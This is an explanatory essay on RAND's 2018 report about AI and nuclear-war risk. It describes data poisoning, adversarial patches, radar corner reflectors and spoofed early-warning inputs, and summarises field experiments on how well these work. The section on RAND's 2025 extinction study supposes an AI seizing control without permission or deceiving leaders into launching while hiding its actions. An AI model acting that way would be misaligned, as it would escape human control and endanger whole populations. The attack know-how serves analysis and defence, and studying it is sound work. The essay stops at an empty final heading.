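# RAND's Analysis of AI, Deception and the Risk of Nuclear War

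## What did RAND ask in 2018, and what did its experts say?

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) is a report by Edward Geist, a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, both of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation. RAND published it as part of Security 2040, a project on the dangers that new technologies might bring by 2040. Geist and Lohn wanted to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) would make relations between nuclear powers more or less stable by then, and in 2017 they asked AI researchers and nuclear specialists at three workshops.

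Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could badly weaken nuclear deterrence by 2040 without ever controlling a weapon. The experts worried mainly about AI that finds an enemy's missile launchers and AI that advises leaders in a crisis. Geist and Lohn thought that rivals' beliefs about such systems would matter at least as much as the systems' real abilities. *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, RAND's brochure on the project, describes how a state that thinks it must use its weapons or lose them could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. Geist and Lohn also thought AI could lower the risk, for instance by making warning systems more reliable.

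### Why it matters that missiles can hide

By the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering an all-out attack. This mutual assured destruction discouraged all-out attacks but did little to deter smaller ones. If Soviet armies had invaded western Europe, an American president with no threat but all-out attack would have had to choose between giving in and starting a war that would destroy American cities too. American strategists therefore developed the doctrine of assured retaliation, under which any provocation would meet a fitting and effective response. The British defence minister Denis Healey reckoned that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

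A state's second-strike force is the weapons it expects to survive a first strike and can use to retaliate. Missiles in fixed silos lost much of their protection as enemy weapons grew more accurate, so the United States, Russia and China put warheads on submarines or on launchers that move by road or rail. Counterforce attacks are meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them, and anything that makes submarines or mobile launchers easier to find helps such attacks. A state with better sensors may have no plan to attack, but its rival cannot be sure of that and may back down in a crisis because it feels exposed. Geist and Lohn explain that this is why states want the ability to target a rival's nuclear weapons, even though it makes everyone less safe.

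Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no significant incentive to strike first, escalate or take other provocative steps. Geist and Lohn divide it into three kinds, according to the time scale:

- First-strike stability holds when no state can attack out of the blue without fearing a devastating reply.
- Crisis stability is about keeping a confrontation, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, from escalating.
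- Arms race stability holds when neither side has a military advantage that it could exploit, so that long-term competition stays manageable.

These goals conflict. The threat of a huge, automatic reply is the best protection against a surprise attack, but it is very dangerous in a crisis, when leaders are moving forces around to send signals and may misread one another. Launch under attack, a policy of firing one's missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands, poses the same problem. It prevents an enemy from destroying the missiles on the ground, but leaders have only minutes to decide. They also depend entirely on early warning, the satellites, radars and analysis that a state uses to determine whether someone has launched missiles at it. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack.

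Geist and Lohn thought that fear of being tracked had already pushed Russia toward a more dangerous posture. Russia had planned to scrap its large silo missiles and rely on mobile ones. Then it began to doubt that the mobile launchers would survive, and it invested in a new silo missile, the Sarmat, which it would probably have to fire during an attack or lose. If Geist and Lohn read Russian thinking correctly, the prospect of better American tracking was enough on its own to cause this shift.

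The number of nuclear powers makes this worse. Lohn and Geist (2018) pointed out in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that in the 1970s, four of the five declared nuclear powers aimed their weapons mainly at the fifth, the Soviet Union. Now there are nine nuclear powers, with overlapping rivalries. If the United States learns to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, Russia and China have to consider whether the same technology will work on theirs.

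### The three workshops

RAND held the first workshop at its Santa Monica office on May 1, 2017, with 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers assumed that world politics is easier to predict than AI, so they began with four political scenarios. In the first, the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead by the early 2030s. In the second, China reaches parity with both countries. In the third, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In the fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China. The participants worked out what forces each side would have and looked for ways a nuclear state might want to use AI. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably be destabilising, though they also supposed that every destabilising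 technology has a stabilising counter.

The first two scenarios have proved fairly accurate. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists American concern about China's nuclear buildup as one reason. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, but with conventional weapons.

The San Francisco workshop, on May 25, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as AI people, five as national security people, three as both and four as neither. They split into groups to discuss, among other things, whether AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural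 network produces fakes and a second tries to tell them from real examples, and the fakes become increasingly convincing. The group held that most machine learning is intrinsically open to manipulation, so a state could use such methods to keep its launchers hidden.

The last workshop took place in Arlington, Virginia, on June 9. Its 15 participants included officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Eight focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly AI policy rather than research. RAND asked them how they would protect American forces from an enemy that was using AI to find them. They proposed attacking the enemy's sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. They reached no consensus on fooling AI, the issue that had divided the San Francisco workshop, and Geist and Lohn suspected that most of them did not know the technical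 details well enough. So the people closest to policy never really tested the report's most distinctive idea, that AI is easy to fool.

There are other reasons to be careful with the results. The three meetings had 50 places in all, RAND chose whom to invite, and the officials at Arlington were American. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot check how much any speaker knew. Geist and Lohn give no vote counts or probabilities. They write that participants "seemed to agree" or that "some" held a view, and a reader cannot tell whether "some" means two people or ten. They also admit that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their profession, so the workshops may have underrepresented the Complacents, Geist and Lohn's name for experts who expect AI to change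 little.

Later researchers asked for numerical forecasts, which RAND's workshops had not done. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. They asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The survey also touched on RAND's main worry by asking how the forecasts would change if missile submarines became easier to detect. The median participant would not have changed their forecast. But the median expert thought the risk would fall by a fifth if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and held off on high-risk uses.

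Numerical forecasts can also be hard to interpret. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked skilled forecasters whether neural networks would be an essential part of American or Chinese nuclear command systems by 2028. The medians were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The forecasters thought China was more likely to do it, but they gave it the lower number because the question counted only cases that became public by 2038, and they expected China to keep the secret better. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study describes a worse case. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month, and their highest answer was about four million times their lowest. Probabilities from the RAND workshops might have been just as scattered,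 but a count of hands would still have shown how large each camp was.

### Four possible futures for AI

How much AI could disturb the nuclear balance depends on how capable it becomes, and the workshop participants were familiar with four schools of thought on this. The first expects superintelligence, meaning machines that vastly outmatch people. In the second, a "limited breakout", AI improves suddenly and greatly but remains worse than people at some things. In the third, AI reaches much the same level as in a limited breakout, but through continuous incremental progress. Geist and Lohn found this arguably the most plausible reading of recent trends. In the fourth, progress might level off once current techniques mature. Geist and Lohn call this an "AI winter" in their summary but an "AI plateau" in the main text, where they distinguish the two because in past winters money and public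 interest dried up while research continued.

They set aside the first and last cases. A superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, so nuclear policy would hardly matter, and a plateau would leave things roughly as they were. The argument for dismissing a plateau is weaker than it looks, because Geist and Lohn concede that one could come after much more progress and create many of the same problems. The two middle cases remained, in which AI is powerful but still makes mistakes. The participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI gains a new ability, before anyone knows its limits.

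As of late 2026, AI is still fallible, as Geist and Lohn assumed, but its progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason through a problem before they answer. The abilities that the workshops imagined for 2040 could therefore arrive well before then, and setting superintelligence aside is harder to justify than it was in 2018.

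### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the experts' opinions about those middle cases into three camps, though other people might have sorted them differently. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, a popular account of the same workshops, also describes three perspectives, but it treats hacking and tampering with training data as reasons for scepticism about AI, whereas Geist and Lohn used them to define a separate camp.

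The Complacents' argument about launchers is strong. They held that an AI hunting for launchers would never get enough data and could not tell real ones from decoys, even by 2040. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later article in the Texas National Security Review, adds that locating one launcher at one moment achieves little. An attacker has to track all of them at once across a large country, pass their locations to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the enemy tries to hide them. The Complacents also thought that judging whether to escalate a nuclear crisis was so broad a task that an AI better at it than people would have to be better than people at nearly everything, so this argument reassures only people who think general machine intelligence is far off.

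The Alarmists could accept most of this and still worry. In their view, a tracking system does harm as soon as the other side believes it works, because a state that expects to lose its second-strike force will feel pressure to strike first or build more weapons. Some of them would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. A few participants had worked with earlier programs of this kind and found them inept and unable to account for the emotional and ethical side of the choice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly think current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. The Alarmist case depends on how frightened states become, and there is little evidence on that beyond examples like the Sarmat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes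 that there are logical arguments for either side but not yet the evidence to settle the matter.

The Subversionists start instead from the fact that an adversary can trick AI. An enemy might hack it, corrupt the data it learns from or feed it misleading inputs, and demonstrations had already shown that a small effort could have a large effect. Some researchers expected this weakness to last for years. It could make nuclear war less likely or more likely, depending on whose AI is fooled. Suppose one state builds an AI that finds mobile launchers. If the other state is confident that it can fool the system, it can trust its second-strike force again and has no reason to fire early. But if the AI belongs to the defender and watches for incoming missiles, an attacker who is confident of fooling it may decide that a first strike would go unanswered, and would find out only after launching if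 that was wrong.

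## How could fooling an AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

### Hacking, poisoned data and misleading inputs

Geist and Lohn describe three ways to subvert an AI system. The most familiar is hacking, which threatens anything that runs on computers. An intruder can change the data going into the AI, the answer coming out, or the answer on its way to an officer's screen, all without touching the AI itself. A state would guard a nuclear system closely, but few targets would be worth more effort to its rivals.

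Data poisoning means tampering with the data a machine-learning system learns from so that it later makes mistakes. An insider might swap files, or an attacker might plant false examples in public data that developers later collect. A state can also poison a rival's data without direct access to it, by behaving misleadingly while the rival watches. For example, a country might always send its missile launchers out with the same escort vehicles. An AI trained on pictures of those convoys may come to rely on the escorts to identify the launchers, and could then miss launchers that travel without escorts in a war.

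Input manipulation targets an AI system that has already been trained. The attacker presents an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that the system misreads it. By 2018 researchers had made image-recognition systems give whatever label they chose by altering images too slightly for people to see. The attacker does not need access to the trained system, so guarding it well is not a complete defence. Systems with nuclear uses would be harder to attack this way. A system that judges a crisis might take in many kinds of information rather than only pixels, and an attacker might have to move forces in a certain pattern or release statements in a certain order to fool it. Geist and Lohn think this is possible in principle.

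RAND's analysis says nuclear uses of AI are especially exposed to deception because developers have no real data to train on. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there has never been a nuclear exchange. Simulations, wargames and exercises can fill some of the gap. Human leaders have no experience of nuclear war either, which is a reason to distrust confident advice about it from generals as well as from AI.

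The other reason is that a rival state wants a nuclear system to fail and works against it, perhaps for years, whereas everyone involved with a navigation app wants it to succeed. The nuclear system's owner may not discover the weakness until the system is needed.

### Hunting mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is safe as long as the enemy does not know where it is. Without knowing its location, an attacker would have to bombard the whole area the launcher patrols. Cold War planners hoped to shrink that area by studying how the Soviet Union usually moved its missiles. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into target plans for B-2 bomber crews.

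Even if an AI finds a launcher, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn cite a RAND model in which an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover one launcher if the warheads took ten minutes to arrive. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough. The model is unpublished research by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions about a launcher's speed or toughness.

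A simple calculation shows where numbers of this size come from. It is an illustration and does not reproduce RAND's model. A launcher that moves at 40 km/h for 10 minutes may be anywhere within 6.7 km of where the attacker last saw it. If each weapon destroys launchers within 4 km, the number of weapons needed is at least the ratio of the two areas:

(6.7 / 4)² ≈ 2.8

The attacker needs at least three weapons, but complete coverage in this example takes six because circles cannot fill a larger circle without overlapping. The attacker could use fewer if there are few roads.

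The area grows with the square of the time, so halving the time cuts the area to a quarter. After three minutes the launcher can be at most 2 km away, and a single weapon is enough. This is why close-range missiles do so well in RAND's figures, and why Geist and Lohn thought that even conventional weapons might work with flights of a few minutes. That possibility worried them because a threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe than a nuclear one. AI that recognizes launchers better can help the attacker establish where the launcher was when last observed, but making up for its movement since then requires a new observation during the flight, passed on to a weapon that can change course.

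Deception also changes how many warheads an attack needs. At three warheads for each launcher, an attack on 100 launchers needs 300 warheads. If the AI also mistakes 100 decoys for launchers, the attack needs 600. The attacker uses no warheads on a launcher that the AI misses, but that launcher survives and can fire back.

Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Nobody fears a system that is plainly useless. If one plainly worked, the other side would know that it could no longer rely on its mobile launchers and could look for an alternative. When a system nearly works, neither side knows whether the launchers are vulnerable. The attacker would have to place missiles near the launchers' patrol areas, and its chance to strike might last only minutes, so it would feel pressure to take it. The defender would see those missiles gathering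 near its borders and might conclude that it had to launch its own before they were destroyed. These pressures could arise even if the AI didn't work well. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree, with verification, to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers, which would not require limits on the AI itself.

A defender's confidence in spoofing could break this cycle, as the Subversionists argued, but stability also requires the attacker to doubt its AI. If the defender keeps a working trick secret, the attacker may go on trusting its AI, launch what it expects to be a disarming strike, and then suffer retaliation from launchers it never found. If the defender reveals the trick to deter an attack, the attacker can train its AI to recognise it. Spoofing is most stabilising when the attacker knows that its AI can be fooled but not how, and Geist and Lohn do not explain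 how a defender would bring that about.

### The AI adviser

Geist and Lohn thought the United States would more probably use AI to advise human decision-makers than connect it directly to missile launchers. In 2017 the program AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, and its developers were moving on to StarCraft, a computer game with armies, supply lines and hidden information. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and that commanders who had watched it win would then treat its suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers. Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders taking a computer's advice on nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it. Younger participants seemed more open to the idea, and their generation will be in charge by 2040.

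A bad AI adviser causes harm when the government that owns it trusts it too much, whereas an AI that hunts for missile launchers can cause harm because a rival overestimates it. Success at everyday tasks, such as planning a drive, makes a government more likely to trust an adviser too much, although it is very little evidence of how the system would handle a nuclear crisis.

An enemy could exploit that trust. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who thinks they have found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI will classify as safe even as missiles are on their way.

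One of the two remedies Geist and Lohn propose is adversarial testing, in which people try to fool the system before anyone relies on it. They admit that this works fully only if the testers anticipate every attack an enemy might invent. They call that an impossibly tall order, though one that every military system faces.

Geist and Lohn's bolder idea is to give the algorithm to the rival. If both governments can see how the adviser would react to any move, neither should miscalculate. But the rival could also work out exactly how far it can go without triggering a response, or search at leisure for inputs that fool the adviser. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even when the enemy has a copy, which is good practice here too, but a cipher can be public because its users keep a key secret, and a shared neural network has no such key. The proposal therefore needs an AI that resists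 manipulation, and the rest of Geist and Lohn's argument gives reasons to doubt that anyone will soon have one.

### What governments have promised

It is hard to tell from public sources how much nuclear command systems already use AI. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to these systems to process more information faster, but he does not name any particular system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls AI's role in national security "still-nascent" across the nuclear-armed states.

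Governments have been more open about keeping humans in charge. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements to that effect from seven nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. In American military usage, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until an operator selects and authorises it. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it does not need their approval to engage.

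How well a promise of human control guards against deception depends heavily on its wording. At their meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who ordered a launch because a spoofed AI had reported an attack would still have kept that promise. Congress wrote a similarly narrow rule into the defence act for 2025, which concerns human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, when they promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. This broader wording covers the analysts who prepare the information, but it does not ensure that they could spot a fake.

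Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At a UN conference on December 4, seventy-five countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

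Analysts disagree about whether such promises would hold. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, and that AI raises the risk through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating automatically if the leadership was dead. However, the Soviet Union seems to have rejected the fully automatic version in favor of Perimetr, which passed launch authority to officers in the field, and this weakens the precedent. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian media have claimed that Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI. The dispute matters less for the problem of deception, because an AI adviser that has been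 fooled can do damage even when a human makes every decision.

### Masked attacks and phantom attacks

An AI can make two kinds of error, and an enemy can try to cause either. A false negative is a failure to detect something real. A false positive is a detection of something that is not there. What follows depends on the system's job:

| AI system | False negative | False positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
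| Launcher hunting | A real launcher escapes notice and survives to retaliate | The attacker wastes warheads on a decoy |
| Early warning | Masked attack: real missiles are on their way and no alarm sounds | Phantom attack: an alarm sounds and no missiles are on their way |

An attacker who makes real missiles look harmless is trying to mask an attack, and this is the warning error that Geist and Lohn develop. Masking defeats launch under attack, in which a state fires its missiles before the incoming warheads land, but submarines at sea can still retaliate afterward. It is therefore most tempting against a state that relies on launch under attack, or against one whose submarines and mobile launchers the attacker thinks it can also find.

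Geist and Lohn give phantom attacks much less space. They mention the Soviet false alarm of 1983, note that such an incident could lead officials to retaliate against an attack that never happened, and hope that AI will make early warning more reliable. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) also list improved confidence in warning among the opportunities that commercial technology offers. Neither the 1983 malfunction nor the hope for better sensors involves an enemy who wants to cause a false alarm. That idea was not obscure, since RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) opens with a scene from the film *WarGames* in which a computer fills the screens of an American command centre with a simulated Soviet attack.

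On September 26, 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet bunker, and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen in front of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty. According to the World Economic Forum, the computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov judged it to be false. The system showed only five missiles, and he later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five.

Someone faking an attack could avoid that mistake. They might hack the link between the sensors and the display, or feed the warning system signals it classifies as missiles, and they could make the attack look large. The officers on duty would then have a few minutes to compare the alarm with other sensors. If those sensors also showed an attack, or if the officers trusted the AI's overall assessment, the warning would go to the head of state, who would have to decide before the supposed warheads arrived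 whether to fire. If that leader fired, the other side would detect real missiles and have strong reason to retaliate.

A faked attack would be more convincing during a crisis. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, and that the warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. An alarm then has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a severe crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a hundred, the same alarm has about a 99 percent chance of being real. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A deceiver, unlike a malfunction, can wait for a crisis. The 99 percent figure would then be wrong, because it assumes a false-alarm rate measured when no enemy was trying to set off the alarm.

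Satellites and ground radars could still stop the sequence, because they work on different principles and an attacker would have to fool both. That protection weakens if one AI performs data fusion, combining all the sensors' reports into a single estimate, because corrupting that AI could make every sensor appear to agree. A sceptical officer could also stop the sequence, but better AI may weaken this safeguard too. Someone whose system had been right for twenty years would have less reason than Petrov had to doubt a warning. Kimball warns of this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, and says that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it.

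Time is the most dependable safeguard. Launch on warning may leave minutes for a decision, but in other situations leaders may have days or weeks, according to the Arms Control Association. A government that trusts its forces to survive a first strike and retaliate can wait to see whether anything explodes. If nothing does, it will know the warning was false. Kimball recommends that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, though these would not stop a president who believed a false report from ordering a strike.

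The motive for faking an attack is less obvious than the motive for masking one, because a state that convinced its rival that missiles were coming would risk a nuclear strike on itself. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight is a more likely culprit. A rival might also cause a series of smaller false alarms to teach the other side to ignore its warning system before launching a real attack.

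### RAND's 2025 study of extinction

RAND returned to deception in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by looking for such scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

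RAND's researchers, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might put AI into the decision chain on purpose, an AI might gain control without permission, or deception might persuade people to fire. The researchers divide deception into "soft" and "hard" kinds. Soft deception uses messages about adversaries and political systems to make decision-makers think a nuclear strike is necessary. Hard deception, such as a phantom attack, relies on manipulated technical data or signals.

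The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction by any of these routes. But that finding rests mostly on the physical effects of nuclear weapons, not on how hard it would be to trick a government into using them. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. He still calls such a war cataclysmic. A false alarm that led to the destruction of dozens of cities would not disprove the study's hypothesis.

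In 2018, Geist and Lohn worried about people fooling an AI, and Vermeer's team later asked what an AI could do by fooling people. Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it while hiding its actions, and keep running after society collapsed. A nuclear war could start over a phantom attack without any of these conditions.

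## How well does fooling AI sensors work in practice?

When Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that an enemy could fool AI, their evidence came from laboratory demonstrations. The nearest thing to a military test came from Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report that Lohn co-wrote. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI threaten the US Defense Department less than academic research implies, because such attacks are hard to design and harder to use in the field. Their experiments are now old, but later research has also mostly found that it is harder to fool AI by altering a real object than by altering a digital image. Much simpler tricks have worked in Ukraine.

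### RAND's 2022 experiments

Zhang and colleagues imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI analyses each stream, another system combines the results, and a person reviews whatever the AI flags. The enemy wants the AI to miss the asset, which would be a false negative. The team concentrated on deceptions that an enemy could create physically, in front of the sensor, because they reasoned that an intruder already inside the computer network could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels.

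Their first experiment measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars and ships, and it got 73 percent right. Then they altered the pictures to mislead it. Accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker had an exact copy of the network. It still fell to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training data and had to practise on a substitute. Secrecy protected the network very little, as the Subversionists would have expected. But the attacker could change every pixel, which is impossible with a photograph that a satellite has yet to take.

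The team also tried some defences. In one, it trained three networks and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. Each network had only a third of the data to learn from, and these weaker networks scored 10 to 12 percent under the attack that left the original at 18 percent. Scrambling the pixels before analysis made the attacks much less effective but also reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

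The second experiment, in California's Mojave Desert, tested adversarial patches, which are colourful patterns computed to distract an image-recognition system. The team attached printed patches to a Jeep and laid others along its route while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. When the team inserted the patches digitally into existing images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models tested. In the desert, the patches worked only up to about 100 feet, where they could make a model detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

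*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper on the same filming, calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". This is a stronger claim than the RAND report's, which allows for some effect at low altitude. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues admit that they judged some results by eye, did not vary the conditions systematically and did not optimise any of the models for the desert. One model often mistook the Jeep for a building, which makes it harder to tell a patch's effect from the model's own mistakes.

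The team tested radar deception in a computer simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. A corner reflector is a cheap metal shape that sends a radar pulse back toward its source and appears as a bright spot. When the team simulated one-foot reflectors on top of military vehicles, the AI's average precision, a score for both locating and identifying the vehicles, fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the AI on pictures with reflectors brought its score back up to 56 percent. A bright spot may also draw an analyst's attention to the place the enemy wants to hide.

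The last experiment tested software that identifies speakers in Mandarin recordings, and it named the right person 82 percent of the time. The sophisticated attack, which adds computed static too faint for people to notice, lowered accuracy to 70 percent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the sampling rate, which degrades the sound, lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sophisticated attack's inventors designed it to fool transcription software. It worked much better against that software, which transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward" even though people still heard the original words. But that attack required complete knowledge of the software, and it failed once the team played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio.

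### A detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a patch would not protect a moving vehicle even if it worked 99 percent of the time. They assumed video with 30 frames a second. If the AI spots the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, the number of detections per second is:

30 × 0.01 = 0.3

An AI with a 1 percent chance of detecting a vehicle in each frame of video, at 30 frames per second, would detect it once every 3.3 seconds on average. The chance that it misses the vehicle in all 300 frames over ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Software could then join the detections into a track of the vehicle's movements.

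This calculation assumes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note, that errors are independent from frame to frame. In practice they probably aren't. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene from the same angle and in the same light, so a patch that fools the AI in one will probably fool it in the next. At the extreme, an AI that spots the vehicle in 1 percent of all frames might spot it throughout one drone flight in every 100 and miss it throughout the other 99.

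The argument also depends on continuous video. A satellite that takes one picture as it passes overhead has only one chance to detect a target, and occasional detections are useful only if they stand out from the AI's false positives. However, the 99 percent figure was hypothetical, and the patches in the desert fell far short of it at height.

### What other experiments have found

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already reported better results than RAND with printed patches. The team put patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from about 40 metres up in one location and 60 metres in another. The detector's confidence that it was seeing a car fell by 25 to 85 percent, depending on the car and the conditions, though a detector can lose confidence and still report the car. RAND's patches stopped working at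 100 feet (30 metres), which is lower than both heights. A likely reason for the difference is that Du and colleagues designed their patches using footage of the places where they would later test them, while the RAND team used existing collections of aerial images. A state that wants to hide a launcher, however, cannot choose the angle or height from which its rival will look.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds no new field evidence, because its table of physical results repeats the figures from Du and colleagues. It does report its own digital tests, in which the patches cut a detector's average precision from 56 percent to between 6 and 11 percent.

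Digital attacks can still be very effective. In *ColorFD* (2026), four plain-coloured patches on each aircraft hid 79 to 88 percent of the aircraft in a set of overhead images, depending on the detector. The attacker didn't need to know a detector's inner workings, but had to see how its scores changed as the patches changed. An enemy would rarely be able to do that with a secret military system.

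Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how quickly a decal's effect fades with height. In their simulation, a printable decal seen from almost directly above fooled one AI model 69 percent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but 3.6 percent at 50 to 63 metres. They then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to such heights. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range worked.

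Twenty-one failures do not prove that the decal never works. If its true success rate were 13.3 percent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be:

(1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05

The researchers therefore give 13.3 percent as an upper bound, which is consistent with the 12.1 percent their simulation predicted. They warn against citing the bound for full-size vehicles outdoors. They also found that half to nine-tenths of the decal's apparent success against object detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. Other studies that did not check for this may have overstated their success rates.

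Radar attacks have been tested only in simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to put four corner reflectors on and around a vehicle to mislead a recognition model from many angles. In simulation, these arrangements succeeded 69.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for random ones, and using eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 percent. But the attacker has to place each reflector precisely and may have to realign them all when the vehicle moves, which is a serious drawback for a mobile launcher. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on this kind of radar system. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, think electronic jamming could be used to carry one out.

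These experiments weaken the Subversionists' argument without refuting it. A country could not safely rely on printed patterns to protect its second-strike force. But most of the researchers attacked small or old models that anyone can download, and the models that armies use in 2026 may be harder or easier to fool. The RAND team also had reasons to think that the published results overstate how well these attacks work. They could not reproduce some of the attacks they tried, and they suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples.

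### Why several sensors are harder to fool

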